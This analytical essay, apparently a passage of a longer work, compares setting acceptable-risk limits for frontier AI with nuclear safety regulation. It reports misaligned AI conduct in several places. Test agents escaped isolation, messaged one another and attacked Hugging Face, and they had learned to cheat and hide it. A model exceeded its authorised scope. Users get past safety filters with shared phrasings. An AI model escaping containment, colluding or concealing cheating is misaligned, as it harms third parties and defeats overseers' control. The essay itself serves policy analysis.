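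*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists problems still unresolved in April 2026. Developers measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model, competitors' models and an earlier state of the world, so two companies can report a small marginal risk and mean different things. The paper also warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows without anyone noticing, as it does with the five further models above.

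There is also no agreed way to combine risks. A model might pose an acceptable risk of biological misuse but an unacceptable risk of cyberattack, while speeding up medical research. Some industries let a reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another, but Ziosi and colleagues found little work on whether that makes sense for harms as different as deaths, fraud and discrimination. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release.

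### What developers say they would tolerate

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed 12 companies' safety policies. The researchers, mostly from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risk, another scored those on governance, and two more then checked the scores for consistency.

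Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. The lack of methods in a young field therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores, though even the combined best commitments fell far short of the researchers' standard.

On stating a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, nobody reached 25 percent. These three scored highest:

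| Developer | Harm described in its policy | Probability it would accept | Score for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Named catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | Not stated | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack | Not stated | 13% |

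These descriptions do not define how much risk is too much because they include no probability. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 deaths and an even chance of 100 deaths involve the same harm but very different risks. The American nuclear safety goals of 1986 left out important harms, but an analyst could calculate whether a plant met the goals.

Stelling and colleagues also found that no company described how it had chosen its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice. None set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards could fail, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into answering a forbidden question. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, had cyber abilities that exceeded the draft's thresholds.

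The scores measure what companies have written down, not how safely they work, so a careful company with a short policy may score worse than a careless one with a long policy. Some of SaferAI's researchers had also helped write the standard they used to judge companies, and SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 draft its policy, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for each score. The finding about probabilities depends less on their judgement than the rankings do, since anyone can check whether the documents contain a probability.

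### The verdicts of 2026

The assessment covered the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published reports about risk and plans for reducing it.

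Under the new rule, Anthropic's decision to pause depends partly on how far competitors have got, so it could pause over a model when it was well ahead and continue with an equally dangerous one when it was not. A company in Anthropic's position can argue that if it stops alone, less careful companies will build the most capable models.

Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The rating was "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. Outsiders can tell from the change that the company thought the risk had grown, but not whether it had doubled or risen a hundredfold, or what rating would have stopped a release. The British nuclear bands are also described in words, but each has a yearly probability of death attached to it.

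In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale for cyber abilities. It began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

The version of OpenAI's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed included a promise to "halt further development" at critical thresholds. In August OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and it presumably judged the later safeguards good enough to continue. That judgement was separate from the "Critical" rating, which described what Astra could do. The safety of the release depended on how often someone would get past the restrictions.

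OpenAI then held back its next model because of how it behaved rather than how capable it was. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, so the company shelved a public release planned for October. The reports give no threshold for how reliable the model had to be.

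The decision is good evidence that a company can stop a valuable product without a numerical risk limit, but much weaker evidence that the company would stop again at the same level of risk, because outsiders do not know what that level was.

### Who fills in the number

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal standard. It requires providers of high-risk systems to judge whether the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable, but it sets no probability threshold. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

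The article covers AI built into regulated products and uses such as sorting job applications. Separate rules apply to the general-purpose models most likely to contribute to a catastrophe. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Training compute is easy to measure, but Koessler and colleagues consider a compute threshold suitable only for deciding which models need closer examination.

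A developer can show that it meets the rules for these models by signing the EU's 2025 code of practice. Signatories must define criteria for accepting risk and leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for tests that underestimate a model, later improvements to it, and users who get around its safeguards. A signatory may express its risk estimate as a probability or as a label such as "moderate". The company writes the criteria into its own policy, which it sends to the EU's AI Office. Officials can question the policy, but the code does not give them a risk limit to compare it with.

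California also relies on developers' own policies. Its law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their policies, and a company that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to keep successful attacks on its filters below 1 percent takes much more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards, because the first promise can be checked. The law may therefore discourage the precise commitments that would make it most useful.

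Illinois also requires companies to undergo audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. But unless the law or the company sets a limit on acceptable risk, the auditor has no basis for concluding that the remaining risk is too high.

Under all these rules the developer chooses how much catastrophic risk to accept, at least at first. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies usually define acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet the definition. Governments were often slow to set such rules. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

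Lawmakers have good reasons not to write a numerical risk limit into law yet. Developers know their models better than officials do, and a limit based on current tests could soon be out of date. The German Constitutional Court made a similar point about reactors in its Kalkar judgment, but it left the decision on each reactor to licensing officials, not to the company that wanted to build it.

### Fault trees for AI

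Some researchers hope to make the missing number easier to supply by adapting probabilistic risk assessment. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that developers usually test a model's abilities and treat the result as a measure of risk, when it is only one input to an estimate. An analyst also needs to know who might misuse the model, what else they would need, and how much harm would follow.

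Suppose criminals break into companies' computers and demand a ransom. They attack 1,000 firms a month, get into 2 percent of them, and half the victims pay, for a total of ten payments. If AI doubles both the number of firms they attack and their success rate, they receive 40 payments. A test of how well the model writes malicious software would not show this increase, because part of it comes from the number of attacks.

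Ziosi and colleagues describe recent work that follows this approach for nine kinds of cyberattack. The analysts divide each attack into steps, estimate how often it would succeed without AI, use test results to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the figures. Cybercrime is a sensible place to begin because ordinary attacks are common enough for analysts to check some of the estimates, while there is no comparable record for a model that escapes human control.

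Dependent failures are at least as serious a problem for AI as for reactors. Suppose a company uses one filter to screen users' questions and another to screen the model's answers, and each misses 1 dangerous request in 100. If the filters fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the company trained them on the same examples, an unfamiliar phrasing may get past both, much as bad fuel in a shared tank stops two generators.

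Attackers make this worse, because they search for such phrasings and can share the ones that work. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests one day may fail the next against anyone who has read a web page giving a phrasing that gets past it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from several leading companies. A failure rate measured before release is therefore much less stable than a pump's.

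Reactor analysts also have a blueprint, so they know what each valve is for even if they overlook some way it can fail. AI developers do not specify a model's internal workings part by part. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and researchers can explain only some of the result. Touzet and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries supplement probabilities with firm design guarantees against the worst events. Current AI models cannot provide such guarantees, and the team wants more research into systems that could.

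The method can still be useful. The Reactor Safety Study gave poor absolute figures but drew attention to small leaks and human error. A risk model for biological misuse might also show that checking orders for synthetic DNA would prevent more attacks than adding another filter. Analysts could reach that conclusion without an accurate overall probability, but they would need to be roughly right about which steps are hardest for an attacker.

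### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulators have used safety cases since the 1960s. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers write one before each major decision and have an independent reviewer examine it. The developer would have to explain why its test results show that the system is safe, not just list them.

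In their illustrative safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. The evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who try to make the model misbehave. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other tools, after which the developer must write a new case.

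The proposed evidence could not directly establish such a low probability. Any estimate also has to allow for the possibility that the argument behind it is flawed, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders, and that allowance alone could exceed the limit. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as a sketch and acknowledge little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work in any industry.

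*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by specialists in safety engineering, criticizes most work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. To show that an aircraft is safe, engineers rely on decisions made throughout its design as well as on tests, and they keep updating the safety case until the aircraft is retired. An AI developer following this practice would have to justify its choice of training data as well as its final tests. If it had removed detailed information about pathogens before training, for example, its safety case would depend less on filters on the released model.

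Feakins and colleagues also found poor reasoning in published examples of safety cases. One uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why a model that fails those tests could not succeed in some other way. Without that explanation, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

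These criticisms apply to how researchers have used safety cases so far, and developers could answer most of them by starting earlier and explaining more. But even a well-constructed case has to show that a system is safe enough by a standard set outside the case.

### Khlaaf and Myers West's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West consider the lack of an agreed standard for acceptable risk the central problem. Both are at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without its agreed limits. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and a safety case then shows whether a system meets that limit. They criticise Google DeepMind's policy for reversing this order by using a safety case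 to set the limit.

For comparison, Khlaaf and Myers West cite a standard scale for industrial safety systems. A system at the lowest level may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01 percent. A claim that an AI model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" includes no such figure and does not define a catastrophe. It may still persuade an official that the model has passed the kind of test a reactor or an aircraft must pass. Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about military buyers, who might let such a model select targets.

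They also object to who makes the decision. They cite Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with calculating the risk, and they say that American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation. The nuclear record only partly supports this claim, because appointed commissioners and agency officials chose the American and British limits. Those officials were still in a very different position from an AI company that sets its own limit, because they worked for public bodies that published drafts and answered to elected governments, and they did not profit from the reactors.

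Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the best claim to set the limits, but they would not wait for that. Companies are already releasing models, so in their view even a provisional estimate is better than a decision with no stated estimate. Critics can correct a stated estimate, and a company that later raises its limit must explain why. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a recommendation that Starr made without waiting for a public decision, that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. Britain later adopted that figure as its upper limit for the public.

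A provisional risk estimate can also do harm. The figures in the Reactor Safety Study's summary reassured readers more than the evidence justified. An AI company has a stronger commercial reason than a government agency to prefer a low estimate. Once a figure appears in a press release, few people will read the assumptions behind it.

If a company's own analysts, who have an incentive to be optimistic, still put a model's risk above the limit, the company has a strong reason to hold the model back. An estimate below the limit is weaker grounds for release, because the analysts may have missed a route to harm or trusted a filter that someone will soon defeat. To release the model, the company would also need independent reviewers, a safety margin, and a way to withdraw the model if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

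## Who decides for AI, and which nuclear lessons apply

In the 1970s most reactor specialists thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and many people refused to accept the risk anyway. Some people building AI estimate a much higher risk from their own technology. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned over the same fear. Apart from temporary pauses, companies have kept developing more capable models.

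Much of the public is worried too. In mid-September the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico about the danger AI poses to humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

These answers may not express firm beliefs. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone who really expected extinction would presumably rank AI higher, unless they thought politicians could do nothing about it.

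### Where the experts' percentages come from

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. They contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or about 15 percent. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, who were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers look more like rough impressions than calculations.

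The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method in 2022. Specialists argued for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests, but neither group persuaded the other. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about 2 percent, while the AI specialists' was 12 percent.

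In November 2026 the Breakthrough Journal, which generally favours new technology, published a critique of such numbers. The two writers claim no expertise in AI but have spent years criticising environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. They argue that percentages seem precise even though nobody has carefully examined how today's software would lead to the disaster.

The critics' main example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's researchers thought AI could not cause human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people. But they considered it plausible that an AI could secretly manufacture enough greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The critics ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could not also make more warheads.

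The critics are right that these percentages have a weaker basis than reactor estimates, for which Rasmussen's team could count how often pumps and valves had failed. But a poor argument that the risk is 5 percent doesn't show that it is one in a million. The critics also accept that people could do terrible damage with AI, and they want researchers to study plausible routes to catastrophe. An official choosing which routes to block first would still need some idea of how likely each one was.

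### Airline safety and the figure of 4,000

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares expert estimates of AI risk with the level of safety the public expects. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reported that 94 percent of the 933 Australians in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. His team compiled the survey's technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts.

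Noetel puts the toll of commercial flights at about 150 deaths a year, so a risk 4,000 times higher means 600,000 deaths a year. This figure appears to average possible future deaths evenly over the years to 2100, since AI is not killing that many people now. Noetel's article does not show the calculation, but using the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament gives results very close to both of his ratios. The table assumes a world population of 8 billion and a period of 75 years, and counts any catastrophe short of extinction as killing exactly a tenth of humanity.

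| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Compared with 150 deaths in aviation | 3,900 times | 28,000 times |

The arithmetic is sound, but it compares a toll that investigators can count with an average of guesses about something that has never happened. About two-thirds of the superforecasters' total comes from their 0.38 percent estimate of the chance of extinction, which nobody can check. Noetel also misleads readers by asking them to imagine five large airliners crashing every day, because the forecasters thought there would most likely be no catastrophe, with a small chance of an enormous one.

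The ratio also depends on what each risk is measured against. Spread over 8 billion people, 590,000 deaths is a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,500 for each person. Someone who takes ten flights a year, at Noetel's figure of 1 in 30 million per flight, has a yearly risk of 1 in 3 million. For that person, AI would be about 220 times as dangerous as flying, not 4,000 times. A risk of 1 in 13,500 would fall just within the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, but that limit is for individual risk and was not meant for a hazard that could kill everyone at once.

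The 94 percent is also less informative than it seems, because the question did not mention a trade-off. Few people would accept AI that is less safe than an aeroplane if they could have more safety without giving anything up. People judge risks by comparing options, as Fischhoff and colleagues argued in 1981, and other questions in the survey did include a trade-off. Noetel reports that 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

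These answers are better evidence that many Australians would give up benefits for safety, although the choices were hypothetical and respondents had to take the percentages as given. They may also have found it easy to postpone benefits they had never had. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a separate text-message survey in which 25 percent of Australians thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20 percent in 2023.

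### Altman, Amodei and "some bad things"

In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a different trade-off, telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he would not want a world with no scams, misuse or major hacks if that required much tighter control of AI, because he expected people to do far more good than harm with it. He also objected to the idea that one laboratory should keep the most powerful AI and decide how to share the benefits.

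Altman's one exception was a "really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI", which he would not accept, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*.

His distinction is reasonable but incomplete. Societies tolerate card fraud and car crashes, and a rule that prevented every scam would also prevent much useful work. Frequent small harms also give engineers and police a chance to learn, which is apparently what Altman meant by saying that society would work out "the resilience".

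Altman said which outcome he wants to avoid, but he did not explain when a major hack becomes a catastrophe or how unlikely a loss of control would have to be for OpenAI to accept the risk. No design eliminates that risk, so anyone who releases a powerful model accepts some chance of losing control of it.

Adam Carlson, founder of the polling firm Zenith Polls, criticised Altman for asking people to accept bad things without specifying them. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) collected his reply and others, most of them angrier. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, accused AI executives of asking the public to accept harm for the sake of their profits. People who lose their savings to an AI-assisted scam may get none of the benefits that Altman thinks justify such harm. To justify the risk to them, a company would have to offer something beyond a net benefit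 to society, such as compensation or a say in the rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

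The two men disagree less about catastrophe than the coverage suggested. Altman had told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Digital Trends notes that he supports stricter rules in some areas. Anthropic replied to his interview that its proposals apply only to the most advanced models and should give smaller competitors an advantage (Mediafax, *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*). The two men seem to disagree mainly about how freely the public should be able to use powerful models, and how much ordinary misuse to tolerate in return.

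### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

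The Breakthrough Journal article finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In training, the agents had been rewarded for undetected cheating, so they learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, in a poorly secured environment with its usual safeguards switched off. The article compares such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which are meant to expose faults before passengers board.

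This plausibly explains the agents' behaviour, but it is not very reassuring about the company. The Three Mile Island accident also had ordinary causes, and it alarmed people because of what it revealed about the operator and the regulator. Test pilots fly over empty land, but this test harmed a company that had never agreed to take part. The attack was on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

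If the attack was a signal event, opinion of AI should have worsened noticeably afterwards. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives.

| Date of poll | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points between the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March 2026. It had hardly changed since March in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published about eleven weeks after the attack. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which uses a survey from late June, also shows concern growing before the attack.

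Other polls offer at most weak evidence of an effect. In Reuters/Ipsos polls reported by The Straits Times, the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the increase could be due to chance. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent over a year, but it had already been 40 percent in 2023.

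After Three Mile Island, by contrast, opposition to new reactors rose by about 10 points within weeks. The AI attack killed nobody, and no governor had to decide whether to evacuate a city. Quinnipiac's question is also a poor test, because people can fear a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay could also explain any increase in September. The polls therefore do not show that the attack changed public opinion, though they cannot rule out a small effect.

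Polls show that Americans want more caution with AI. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and that most think the country must develop it faster than China.

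### Companies inspecting one another

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, thinks AI companies should copy the nuclear industry's peer review system. Victor, who sits on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), argued in the Los Angeles Times that regulation has two functions, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break rules. INPO concentrates on learning, and he would start an AI version with a few large companies working in the United States.

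He expects difficulties because reviewers need to know what to look for, but companies will not want to lend their best engineers or reveal trade secrets to competitors. He thinks enough engineers care about safety to staff a separate organisation if it pays them well. He considers Amodei's embedded evaluators a step in this direction, but not independent enough. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, has suggested a different model, based on how parts of the financial industry regulate themselves.

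Peer review could help AI companies most by spreading news of near misses. If one company discovers that its training has rewarded agents for hiding their cheating, the others need to hear about it before they make the same mistake. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a similar incident had occurred at Davis-Besse, but the Three Mile Island operators never received clear instructions based on it.

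American power companies in 1979 had much less reason to keep secrets from one another than AI companies do now. Most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so telling another company about a faulty valve did them no harm. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a description of a dangerous new ability may also reveal how to build it.

Power companies also knew that the NRC could shut a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom after the owner ignored INPO's criticism. Victor doubts that the American government can still make such a threat credible, but he may be too pessimistic. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after its release, because tests had shown alarming hacking abilities. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, but being able to suspend a model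 even that briefly gives it some power over a company that ignores its reviewers.

INPO also never decided how much risk the public should bear. It compared plants with the best practice elsewhere, and the best practice among AI companies might still be too dangerous.

### Limits set in public

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that governments, universities and civil society should help set the risk thresholds for stopping a release, with a margin of safety. They point to Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google disclosed this voluntarily, but it had also chosen the threshold and decided for itself whether the model had crossed it.

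In nuclear power, public officials set the limits on risk, and this lesson applies to AI with little change. AI companies know more about their models than officials do, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much danger other people should face.

Applying a limit to AI is harder than setting one, because estimates of the risk vary widely. The superforecasters' estimate of about 2 percent by 2100 corresponds to about 1 in 3,500 a year, and the AI specialists' 12 percent to about 1 in 590. Hubinger's figure is more than 1 in 100 a year. Britain treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. All three AI estimates exceed that limit, and for a far worse event, so a regulator who took any of them seriously could find the risk intolerable without deciding which estimate was right.

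That comparison is between a whole technology and one site. A regulator has to decide about one AI model at a time, and nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from each. British inspectors could convert a risk of one in a million into a radiation dose and measure it, but there is no accepted formula for converting an AI test score into a probability of catastrophe. For now, officials would probably have to enforce a public limit through requirements they can check, such as limits on whether agents in a test can reach the internet, and use the tolerable probability to guide how strict those requirements should be.

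In the United States, even this would need a change of policy. The Standard reports that President Trump argues new restrictions would make it harder to compete with Chinese companies. In late September he met AI executives at the White House, and their companies agreed to police themselves.

### Consent without a site

Swedish and Finnish towns could refuse a nuclear waste repository, and when one did, the waste went elsewhere. A town can also refuse a data centre, and The Straits Times reports that noise from data centres was already angering neighbours before the American elections in November 2026. But the company can train the same model in another state, and the town will still face the risk of people losing control of it. Residents can therefore bargain about noise and electricity bills, but not about that risk.

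Using a product is also poor evidence of consent to the risk it creates for others. Altman speaks of "people having the agency", but a person who chooses to use an AI model cannot consent on behalf of a hospital that somebody else attacks with it. The Australians in Noetel's survey cannot vote for the American officials who oversee most of the companies. Cumbrian farmers similarly had no say in how the Chernobyl reactor was run, but the fallout diminished with distance, whereas a malicious program can reach Australia as quickly as it reaches a company next door to the attacker.

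Polls can show that the public has not agreed to a risk, but they cannot settle the conditions on which people would agree. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, while most people in the CBS poll wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both majorities could be sincere, since people want both safety and the lead.

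The citizens' board in Cambridge is a more promising model, because its members had no stake in the research and could attach conditions to it. A similar national panel for AI could decide, for example, what evidence a company must produce before letting agents run without supervision. The panel would have no authority over companies abroad and would have to meet regularly, because a new model could make its conclusions out of date within months.

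### Limited, justified and open to revision

Staged trials are one way to introduce a technology whose effects nobody can fully predict. In October 2026, van Lier and colleagues developed this idea for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They accept that such robots will sometimes behave in unwanted ways. For the remaining risk to be acceptable, they argue, it must be limited and justified, and people must be able to change the assessment later.

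A risk is limited only if the harm has credible bounds. Van Lier's team would consider how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, what resources the system can use, whether small harms could add up, and whether anyone can undo the damage. They would tolerate a fairly frequent failure if people could contain and repair it, but they would not accept the risk of an irreversible catastrophe just because its probability was low. Altman draws a similar line, but he treats it as a question of what society should tolerate, while van Lier's team expects the developer to show that the limits work.

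Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and whether people who are harmed can get protection or redress. Under this test, a risk would not be justified just because the good outweighs the bad.

The team proposes four stages. Developers first test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities, for example by removing eyes that cannot see. They then look for settings that suit what it can do. Next they assess what it learns in public places, and only then allow it into private homes. They can stop or return to an earlier stage if the risk is larger than expected. The team borrows from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who treats the introduction of a disruptive technology as a social experiment in which careful records are kept and people's well-being comes first.

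The July attack fails every part of this test that OpenAI could have checked beforehand. The limits on the agents did not hold, and Hugging Face had neither accepted the risk nor received any protection from it. OpenAI could still revise its assessment afterwards because it was able to stop the agents. If the agents had copied themselves to computers that OpenAI could not reach, it might have lost that option.

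Häfele thought trial and error was unacceptable for reactors because a single error could do too much harm. For AI, it suits some risks but not others. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and exceed their permissions once in a million tasks. Engineers would see ten incidents a day and could soon tell whether a new safeguard helped. Airliners became safer through this kind of experience. But if one incident in a million led to a catastrophe, the average wait for one would be about 270 years, so engineers would learn almost nothing from several years of trials about how often incidents become catastrophes.

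Even the record of small incidents may soon be out of date. A reactor built in 1980 is much the same machine in 2000, while an AI company may replace its best model several times a year. Experience with the old model is useful only if the new one behaves similarly, and a more capable model may succeed at something its predecessor tried and failed to do. General-purpose models are also harder to introduce in stages than a robot with wheels and a gripper, because the robot's body limits what it can do.

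Staged release is still worthwhile because it limits the number of people exposed at first and gives outsiders time to find faults. It works best when the developer can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, neither the company nor a government can recall every copy. A staged approach would therefore require much stronger evidence before a company publishes a model than before it offers access through its own computers.

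### Waiting for a disaster

According to Gilman, the AI executives Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. Each company may prefer that all of them stop, but a company that stops alone loses business while the others continue. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Power companies in the 1980s faced it less, because an American utility that spent longer on safety did not lose its customers to a utility in another country.

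A binding rule would remove much of the problem within one country, since it would slow every company equally. Between countries, governments would need an agreement and some way to check compliance. Satellites can photograph a reactor's cooling towers, but a training run has no such visible marker. The largest data centres are still hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Gilman that the head of one AI company, whom he did not name, expected no serious regulation until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a larger, irreversible disaster. Russell suggested that a Chernobyl-scale disaster might be a cyberattack that shuts down a country's electricity grid or financial system for weeks, or an engineered disease.

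Victor also reportedly doubts that any AI incident so far has been serious enough to make companies regulate themselves properly. But American nuclear companies and the NRC made large changes after Three Mile Island, an accident that caused no detectable harm to health. They could do so quickly because a regulator with legal powers already existed and every owner had seen one company lose a reactor.

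Governments disagreed about what to do after Chernobyl. Italy gave up nuclear power, while France and Britain went ahead with new reactors. Governments might be just as divided after an AI disaster of that size, and a country that banned AI would still be exposed to models from countries that did not.
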